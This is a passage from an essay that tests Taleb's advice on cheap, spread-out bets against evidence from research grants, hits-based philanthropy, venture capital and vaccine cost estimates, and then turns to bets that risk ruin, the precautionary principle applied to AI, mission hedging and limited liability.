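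The cost of using a discovery, which in option terms is the strike price, can also be high. Hurford and Davis assumed that a malaria vaccine would cost $605 million to develop and another $22 per child to deliver. Taleb's advice to make trials cheaper is sound because of such costs, but calling the option free assumes that trials have already been made cheaper.

### Many small grants or a few large ones?

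Researchers can measure whether returns diminish. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) studied 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution, all with grants from the same national council. They compared the size of each researcher's grants with four measures of impact over four years: papers, citations, citations of the best paper, and very highly cited papers. They then estimated b for each measure and field.

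For the number of very highly cited papers, b was only 0.22 to 0.43. For total citations, it was 0.73 to 1.14, which was consistent with proportionality. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers on any measure.

Their most useful comparison for Taleb's rule is between one researcher and two others who each have half as much money. The better-funded researcher's best paper should attract 58% more citations than the best paper of either of the other two. But on average it attracts 14% fewer than whichever of those two papers is cited more. Funding two researchers produces the better top paper because researchers differ so much for reasons unrelated to funding. The pair also produced 20% more high-impact papers.

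However, these grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, so a university was presumably already paying the researcher's salary. The council therefore got a trained scientist for free with each additional grant. Spreading the money would look less attractive if the funder also had to pay the scientist.

Other studies mostly agree. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) reports that output and citations level off as funding concentrates on an elite. In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (2023), Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino found that researchers with larger grants tended to produce more new topics. This is compatible with diminishing returns as long as the increase is less than proportional. Gigerenzer and colleagues conclude in their review that most studies find diminishing gains past some point, but warn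 that none of these studies assigned grants at random. They add that accelerators, telescopes and large databases need concentrated funding.

The case for spreading bets is stronger if reviewers can't tell which proposals will succeed. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an analysis of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in which better review scores went with more citations and patents. A reanalysis found that almost all of this association came from the top 2% of scores. Among proposals in the top 20%, the scores' predictive accuracy was 0.54, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Funders usually set their cutoff between the top 10% and 20%, where the scores predict least. One response is a partial lottery. The Volkswagen Foundation has piloted one in which reviewers reject the weak proposals, fund the few that everybody considers outstanding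 and draw lots for the rest.

*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (October 2026) compares research topics that appeared in a funder's grants with all candidate topics, and counts how many later became "champions". About 20% of all candidate topics did. The share was 25.5% for topics funded by the Wellcome Trust, 1.26 times the overall rate, and topics funded by the British agency UKRI reached 1.22 times that rate. The share for NIH-funded topics was no higher than the overall rate, within the margin of error.

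An advantage of that size would rarely justify concentrating the money. If results grow with money to the power b, a funder who gives five times as much to a fifth as many people must choose people who are 5^(1−b) times as good as average to produce the same total. That factor is 1 if results are proportional to money, 2.2 if they grow with its square root, and 5 if money makes no difference. A selector with an advantage of 1.26 produces more only if b is above about 0.86. Of the twelve values that Fortin and Currie estimated on their full samples, only the one for citations in chemistry is that high. The calculation is rough because Wellcome's advantage concerns topics, not people, and Wellcome was not trying to pick the best fifth of them.

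### Hits-based giving

Some philanthropists also expect a few successes to make up for many failures, but they put far more effort into choosing. Holden Karnofsky set out this approach in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in 2025. He called it hits-based giving and said he was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution and is often said to have saved a billion people from starvation. Another was Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill.

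Karnofsky acknowledged that he might be looking only at successes. He replied that few prominent philanthropists were interested in each of these issues, so the examples don't come from a huge pool. That limits how many philanthropists could have been forgotten, but each philanthropist could still have paid for many failed projects.

The current version of Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* keeps Karnofsky's central illustration, which compares two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Coefficient considers them equally good because both prevent 500 deaths on average, so hits-based giving does not mean preferring risk. Karnofsky expected risky grants to be the better choice often, partly because other funders avoid them. The current version adds that estimates are more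 often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can favour the safer grant. If the true chance in the example were 7%, the risky grant would prevent only 350 deaths on average.

Taleb distrusts numbers like that 10%, so he would start from the shape of the payoff. The risky grant looks attractive because the possible loss is limited and the possible gain is large. But the payoff would have the same shape if the chance of success were 0.01%, and then $1 million would prevent half a death on average. Making many small grants doesn't solve this, because if each one is a bad bet, so is the whole set. Taleb doesn't have to estimate each grant's chance of success, but he still needs some reason to think that the average grant is worth its cost.

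The two approaches seem to have developed separately. Karnofsky mentions some overlap with *Black Swan Farming*, an essay by the startup investor Paul Graham, but doesn't mention Taleb.

Taleb and Coefficient Giving differ most over how widely to spread money. In 2026 one of Coefficient's funds invited applications from organisations that help people into high-impact careers. It received 474 applications and awarded about $13 million to 28 of them, with other funds expecting to support up to 16 more. An equal split would have given every applicant less than $28,000. Coefficient looks for teams with strong track records and lets specialist staff make decisions without consensus. Taleb's advice to back the right people also involves selection, and he doesn't explain how it fits with an equal split.

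Coefficient names both hits and misses. From 2017 it funded David Baker's laboratory, whose protein-design tools helped earn him a Nobel Prize in 2024. It was an early funder of campaigns to allow more housing, and of campaigns that got over 2,700 companies to promise cage-free eggs. Its research on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through wild mosquitoes, has not yet saved lives. Its advocacy for pandemic preparedness after Covid-19 won little of the proposed government money. A list like this doesn't put results on one scale, so it can't show whether the hits made up for the misses.

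Some of the hits were hard to recognise at first. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), a $250,000 grant in 2019 went to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100. Making a small first grant and then larger ones resembles Taleb's series of short options, and it requires less foresight than picking the winner at the start.

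Reviews of results are still scarce. Coefficient Giving reviewed ten organisations that raise money for effective charities and estimated that they returned about five times what it gave them, after adjusting for quality and for what would have happened anyway. Most met or beat their forecasts, so this portfolio didn't rely on rare big successes. Many grants are harder to judge. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a grant for voting reform in Seattle. The proposal failed, but a rival proposal that opponents had put forward as a distraction unexpectedly passed. Alexander, who runs the grants, isn't sure whether to call that a success.

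Coefficient also considers how much damage a grant could do in the worst plausible case, and wants that case to be acceptable. The example of the two $1 million grants leaves out this risk, because at worst either grant would have no effect.

### What venture capital shows about selection

Both Taleb and Karnofsky point to technology investors. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital*, published figures from Horsley Bridge, which had invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. About 6% of the investments, which received 4.5% of the money, produced about 60% of the returns. The rest of the money earned about 0.42 times the overall average, so it lost money unless the whole portfolio returned more than 2.4 times its cost. *In praise of failure*, which covers deals from 1985 to 2014, reports that around half of all investments returned less than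 they cost.

The figures also imply that the winning deals were about a quarter smaller than average. This fits Taleb's claim that nobody knows the winner ahead of time, although it may only mean that early investments are both smaller and more profitable.

Dixon found that great funds lost money on more of their deals than good funds did, but made up for it with larger wins. Among investments that returned more than ten times their cost, the average return was almost 70 times for great funds and around 20 times for good ones. Dixon, writing on the website of the venture firm a16z, takes this as evidence for pursuing very large wins despite the risk of more frequent losses. But the worst funds also lost money often, and because Dixon sorted the funds by their results, a fund that happened to own one enormous winner would count as great whatever its skill.

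Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, give better evidence that selection works. They followed US venture capitalists from 1996 to 2025 and found that 5% of them made about 90% of the profits. Luck alone would produce some of that concentration when returns have a heavy tail. But investors with five earlier successes were about 7 percentage points more likely to succeed with the next deal, which is 47% above the average rate.

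Part of this advantage comes from access to deals. Jackson and Strebulaev compared investors who narrowly made *Forbes*'s annual Midas List of top venture capitalists with others who narrowly missed it. Those on the list were about 10% more successful over the next few years, mostly through new investments. Making the list doesn't improve an investor's judgment, so it probably made good startups easier to invest in. A grantmaker may gain less from fame, since applicants seldom turn money down.

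Enterprising Investor (2026), a CFA Institute blog, disputes the focus on rare winners, arguing that expected returns respond most to avoiding losses, then to paying sensible prices, and least to proportional improvements in finding winners. This ranking depends heavily on measuring improvements proportionally, because cutting a 50% failure rate by a tenth rescues five deals in 100, whereas raising a 1% hit rate by a tenth adds one hit in 1,000. The result doesn't contradict Dixon's figures, but it is a useful warning to investors who think that getting slightly better at finding winners will make up for overpaying.

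Selection may also be worthwhile in venture capital for a reason that doesn't apply to science. Every dollar in the same funding round earns the same multiple, so b is close to 1, and an investor with even a small edge in picking companies should concentrate on a few. In science, the Canadian grants suggest that a researcher's second $25,000 usually produces less than the first.

### Vaccines against malaria nets

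Vaccines look like an obvious hit for philanthropy, and Hurford and Davis tested this against a safe alternative. They compared seven vaccines with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated nets. Their unit was the cost of preventing the loss of one year of healthy life, including both research and delivery. These are their average estimates for the nets and six of the vaccines:

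| | Vaccinating 60% of the target group in sub-Saharan Africa | Eradicating the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vaccine | $22 | $1.20 |
| Malaria vaccine | $34 | $17 |
| Rotavirus vaccine | $36 | not possible |
| Malaria nets, for comparison | $39 | $39 |
| Measles vaccine | $73 | $3 |
| HIV vaccine | $410 | $900 |
| HPV vaccine | $900 | $200 |

Eradicating smallpox was extremely cost-effective, but several of the other vaccines did much worse than the nets. In a companion essay, Hurford and Davis concluded that vaccines as a group had turned out "merely 'okay'". They also noted that vaccine research could match the nets only if few programmes failed.

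The comparison is a little unfair to research, because research also produced the nets. A Rethink Priorities report, commissioned by Open Philanthropy and written in the winter of 2022–23, included long-lasting insecticidal nets among the research "hits" of the previous two decades. A donor who buys nets benefits from a research bet that somebody else has already paid for. Buying nets can be the best use of the next dollar even if the research that produced them was an excellent investment.

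A misplaced bracket changed one of Hurford and Davis's estimates by a factor of six, and a forgotten consideration then changed it by a factor of 20 in the other direction. With errors that large, the ranking of the malaria vaccine, the rotavirus vaccine and the nets means very little. This supports Taleb's distrust of such estimates, but the payoff's shape wouldn't have helped a donor choose between the malaria vaccine and the HIV vaccine. Both have a small chance of a large gain, and by these estimates the HIV vaccine costs twelve times as much for each year of healthy life.

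## Does the rule still help when a bet can cause a catastrophe?

A failed vaccine programme wastes its budget, but some projects can do as much harm as their funders hoped to do good. *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), by Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea, examines this possibility in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. Effective altruists expect a few projects to do enormous good because they know of extreme examples, because studies find huge differences between charities, and because no efficient market has used up the best opportunities. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the same reasons should lead them to expect a few projects to do enormous harm, since there is also no efficient market to weed out the worst projects, among other parallels.

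They add that estimates of impact multiply many uncertain factors, such as the number of people reached and the effect on each, and that such products tend to have heavy tails. If the effect on each person is negative, the product is just as large but measures harm.

Their "crowding out" argument covers projects that do no direct damage. A funder who takes on a big goal may discourage somebody more competent from trying. Coefficient Giving uses the example of a grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. If that grant kept out a rival team with a 15% chance of the same result, it would prevent 500 deaths on average where the rival would have prevented 750, so making the grant would lead to 250 more deaths on average. If the grant failed where the rival would have succeeded, 5,000 more people would die, as many as the funder hoped to save.

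Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that a funder should judge a type of project by its worst cases as well as its best. If 99 projects save ten lives each and one causes 1,000 deaths, together they do more harm than good. The logic is sound but doesn't show how heavy the harmful tail is for any particular cause. Taleb and Douady classify a bet as fragile if both tails are heavy, however large the upside.

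### Grants for AI safety

Funding for AI safety, which aims to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, may have two heavy tails, with extreme harm possible as well as extreme benefit. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an article recommending a venture capital approach to donations, compares giving to prospecting for gold. A commenter replied that nobody can find a negative amount of gold, but a grant can accidentally make an existential catastrophe more likely. A grant might draw attention to dangerous information, intensify competition between AI companies or bring powerful AI sooner.

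In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen makes a similar complaint about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He says much of this work is well-intentioned but speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. For example, a model that follows instructions reliably is safer in some respects, but it also sells better, and the revenue could pay for a more powerful successor. Lobbying can also backfire, for instance if a clumsy campaign turns one political party against regulation.

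Some effective altruists trace the leading AI companies back to early worries about safety. Others reply that the same researchers would otherwise have worked at companies like Google or Meta under weaker safety cultures. Both claims could be true, since a company can be more careful than its rivals and still speed up the race. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without these companies, so whether their effect was good or bad, and how large it was, remains a matter of judgement.

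In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called simon argues that donors can comfortably back uncertain global health projects because those are unlikely to cause harm. The same reasoning makes it harder to back AI safety research, which might lead to more dangerous AI, or lobbying that might backfire. This argument applies Taleb's rule fairly.

The post's argument has two weaknesses. First, the downside of global health work may not be so limited. Kokotajlo and Oprea list foreign aid and food aid among the kinds of work that could be harmful overall. Second, the post considers only the harm that a donation might cause. A donor who avoids AI safety limits that harm, but everyone remains exposed to whatever danger AI poses. If a grant has a 2% chance of making a catastrophe more likely and a 10% chance of making it less likely by the same amount, refusing to make the grant leaves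 the world in more danger on average.

### Ruin

Limiting the loss doesn't help much if the gambler can still lose everything. Suppose a bet has a 51% chance of doubling the stake and a 49% chance of losing it. Someone who stakes everything each time raises their expected wealth by 2% a round, or about 22% after ten rounds, but has only a 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of having any money left by then. The average comes entirely from the rare gambler who wins every round and ends with 1,024 times the original sum. Everyone else loses everything and can't bet again.

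A gambler betting money can avoid going broke by staking only 2% of current wealth each round, and after 1,000 rounds is typically about 22% richer. This isn't possible when the stake can't be divided.

In 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen put the indivisible version of this bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, Bankman-Fried agreed that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing the existing one, and asked whether he would keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths wouldn't interact, since people might eventually have colonised the second one anyway, but he didn't refuse to play.

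Cowen objected that repeated play would "St. Petersburg paradox" humanity into nonexistence, referring to an old puzzle about a game whose average prize is infinite, though nearly every player wins little. Bankman-Fried answered that repeated play might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

If each extra Earth is worth as much as the first, then playing ten rounds is better on average than playing nine, and eleven is better than ten. A player who maximizes expected value therefore never has a reason to stop, but a player who never stops is certain to lose everything. One can avoid this conclusion by denying that each extra Earth adds as much value as the last, or by giving survival some weight beyond its effect on the average, but Bankman-Fried did neither.

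At Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March 2024, Judge Kaplan called him "willing to flip a coin" over the existence of life on Earth, according to a report quoted in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024). Kaplan also said that Bankman-Fried's trading firm had spent customers' money on risky investments and that the funds "were not his to use".

### The precautionary principle

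Taleb's answer to a bet that risks ruin is to refuse it. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) proposed that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe global harm unless it is almost certainly safe, and that the people who want to act must prove its safety. The principle applies only where harm can spread through the whole system and has a heavy-tailed distribution. For local harm, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

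Variation raises the value of an option, but it also makes ruin more likely, even if the average outcome stays the same. Someone who distrusts the models should be more careful.

Taleb and colleagues refuse to weigh ruin against benefits partly because small risks add up. A one-in-10,000 chance of ruin per exposure becomes 63% after 10,000 exposures. They infer that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as inevitable, which goes too far. If the first exposure carried a one-in-10,000 chance and each later one were half as risky as the one before, the total chance would never exceed one in 5,000.

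They also argue that the harm from extinction lasts forever and is therefore infinite, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. But if doing nothing also carries some chance of extinction, both choices have infinite expected harm and the calculation can't show which is better. They reply that Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so the risk from leaving nature alone is practically zero. That answer is reasonable for traditional crops, but less convincing for a world that already has nuclear weapons and laboratories able to alter viruses, because neither has existed for even a century.

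The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, objects to what he sees as a false belief that nature is benign. Taleb and colleagues answer that they rely on nature's track record and don't assume it is benign, and that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. That distinction answers critics who say the principle would stop people from crossing the road, because one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to others. But it doesn't help people choose between two options that could both lead to global ruin.

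The 2014 paper applies the principle to genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably, but not to small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would stay local. AI seems closer to the crops, since anyone can copy software across borders and many organisations depend on the same few models. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Hunt and Yampolskiy, 2023) explicitly applies the principle to AI and calls for companies to show that their products are safe before release. Taleb and colleagues also prefer removing a threat to adding an intervention against it. By that standard, slowing AI development is acceptable, but building a more powerful AI to guard against the others is the kind of remedy they warn about.

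Delay can also do harm. When supporters of genetically modified crops said that banning them risked famine, Taleb and colleagues compared this to recommending Russian roulette as a way out of poverty. They thought better policy could feed people without the crops, for example by using less American corn for fuel. The same reply works for AI if waiting means slower growth or later cures for diseases, because humanity would survive those losses, even though they could be terrible.

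The reply fails if waiting also risks extinction. Suppose that advanced AI built today has a 10% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise remove every other threat to humanity. A ten-year delay adds a 1% chance of extinction from nuclear war or a pandemic. If the delay cuts the risk from AI to 8%, the total risk falls to about 8.9%, so waiting is safer. If it cuts the risk from AI only to 9.5%, the total rises to about 10.4%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who wants to settle the question needs estimates of the real ones. The principle can put the burden of proof on AI companies, but it can't determine how long a delay is worthwhile.

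### Having money when it is needed

Donors who can't prevent a dangerous development may still be able to prepare for it financially. A climate charity that owns oil shares, for example, has more to spend when the world burns more oil. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran became interested in this idea after the *Los Angeles Times* criticised the Gates Foundation for owning shares in oil companies that harmed the people it was trying to help, according to the American Economic Association (2019). She asked whether some foundations should invest in such companies on purpose. *Philanthropic Endowment Investments in Objectionable Firms* (Roth Tran, 2019) called this strategy "mission hedging" and gave the first formal model of it.

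The donor maximises E[W × U], where W is wealth and U is the usefulness of each dollar. This equals E[W] × E[U] plus the covariance of W and U, which is positive when the donor tends to be wealthier in circumstances where each dollar is more useful. An investment with a poor average return can therefore be good for a donor if it pays off in those circumstances.

Suppose that AI has a 20% chance of advancing very fast, and that a dollar given to AI safety would then be five times as useful. The donor can choose between a sure return of 5% and two risky assets:

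| Investment | Value of $1 if AI is fast | Value of $1 otherwise | Average return | E[W × U] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure return | $1.05 | $1.05 | 5% | 1.89 |
| Asset that gains from fast AI | $1.60 | $0.85 | 0% | 2.28 |
| Asset that loses from fast AI | $0.60 | $1.10 | 0% | 1.48 |

The asset that gains from fast AI wins even though its average return is zero. If its returns in each case stay the same, it beats the sure 5% as long as the chance of fast AI is above about 7%. Its payoff needn't be convex like a put's, as long as it pays when fast AI happens.

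Such an asset is harder to find than it appears from the table. Even AI shares, the obvious choice, may fail as a hedge. In January 2025, Nvidia, which makes AI chips, fell 17% in a day after the Chinese startup DeepSeek demonstrated a cheaper way to develop AI. Cheaper development could plausibly make AI advance faster, so a donor holding Nvidia as a hedge against faster progress would have lost money. Taleb said future falls could be two or three times as large, Fortune (2025) reported.

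Taleb's later comments on AI are also about investors. In February 2026 he said that the rally depended on too few companies and that hedges were essential, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*. He advises Universa, which sells hedges. He also expected bankruptcies among software companies. The OECD's *Nassim Taleb Warns of Potential Market Crash and Bankruptcies* (2026) classified that warning as an "AI hazard", meaning a plausible harm that hasn't happened yet.

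That October, he accepted that AI would transform the world but said that the pioneers of a technology rarely make their investors rich. InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026) cites his example of Apple, which helped create the personal computer market and later came close to bankruptcy. If he is right, AI could advance very quickly while the companies in a donor's hedge fail. A broad holding that includes chipmakers, power companies and companies that use AI would reduce this risk, but it would also rise less if a few companies took most of the profits.

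The donor also has to know when money will be useful. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* cites Holden Karnofsky's more general version of the advice, to end up with more money in the worlds where money is worth more. Those may not be the dangerous worlds. If fast AI left no time to hire researchers, or brought in so much government money that donations hardly mattered, the donor should bet the other way.

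Money from the hedge is useless after extinction. In the example, the sure 5% would do better if, in more than about 71% of the fast-AI cases, extinction came before anyone could spend the money. Even in the other cases, the shares have to rise early enough for the donor to sell them and grantees to use the proceeds.

Buying the hedge might also fund the danger. The American Economic Association's summary of Roth Tran's work plays down this worry, citing a lack of evidence about the influence of individual foundations. The risk does seem small for a modest purchase of listed shares, since the money goes to the previous owner. But a donor who joins a startup's funding round gives money directly to the company, which can spend it on building AI faster.

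### Who bears the loss?

An AI company's shareholders can have a convex payoff even when everyone else has a concave one. Limited liability lets them discard any loss beyond their investment, and other people suffer the rest. The commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* likewise said that a limited liability company is generally never worth less than nothing to its shareholders, whatever harm it causes.

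Suppose a company worth $10 billion considers a project with a 90% chance of earning $20 billion and a 10% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The owners gain $17 billion on average because the most they can lose is the company, so the project follows Taleb's rule for them. Everyone else loses $49 billion on average, even if the company's entire $10 billion goes to compensating them.

Compulsory insurance could make the owners bear some of the loss. If the law required $100 billion of cover beyond the company's own assets, a fair premium would be $10 billion, and the owners would still be $7 billion ahead. They would drop the project only if the required cover exceeded $170 billion. This assumes that an insurer knows the 10% probability of catastrophe, which Taleb would doubt. The insurer's own shareholders have limited liability too, so it might charge too little, collect premiums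 for years and go bankrupt when a claim comes, like the sellers of distant puts.

Neither insurance nor lawsuits can compensate anyone after extinction. The owners would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but each owner weighs the profit against their own risk of death, while everyone else faces the danger without the profit. A requirement to prove safety before release would at least apply while someone could still refuse to allow it.
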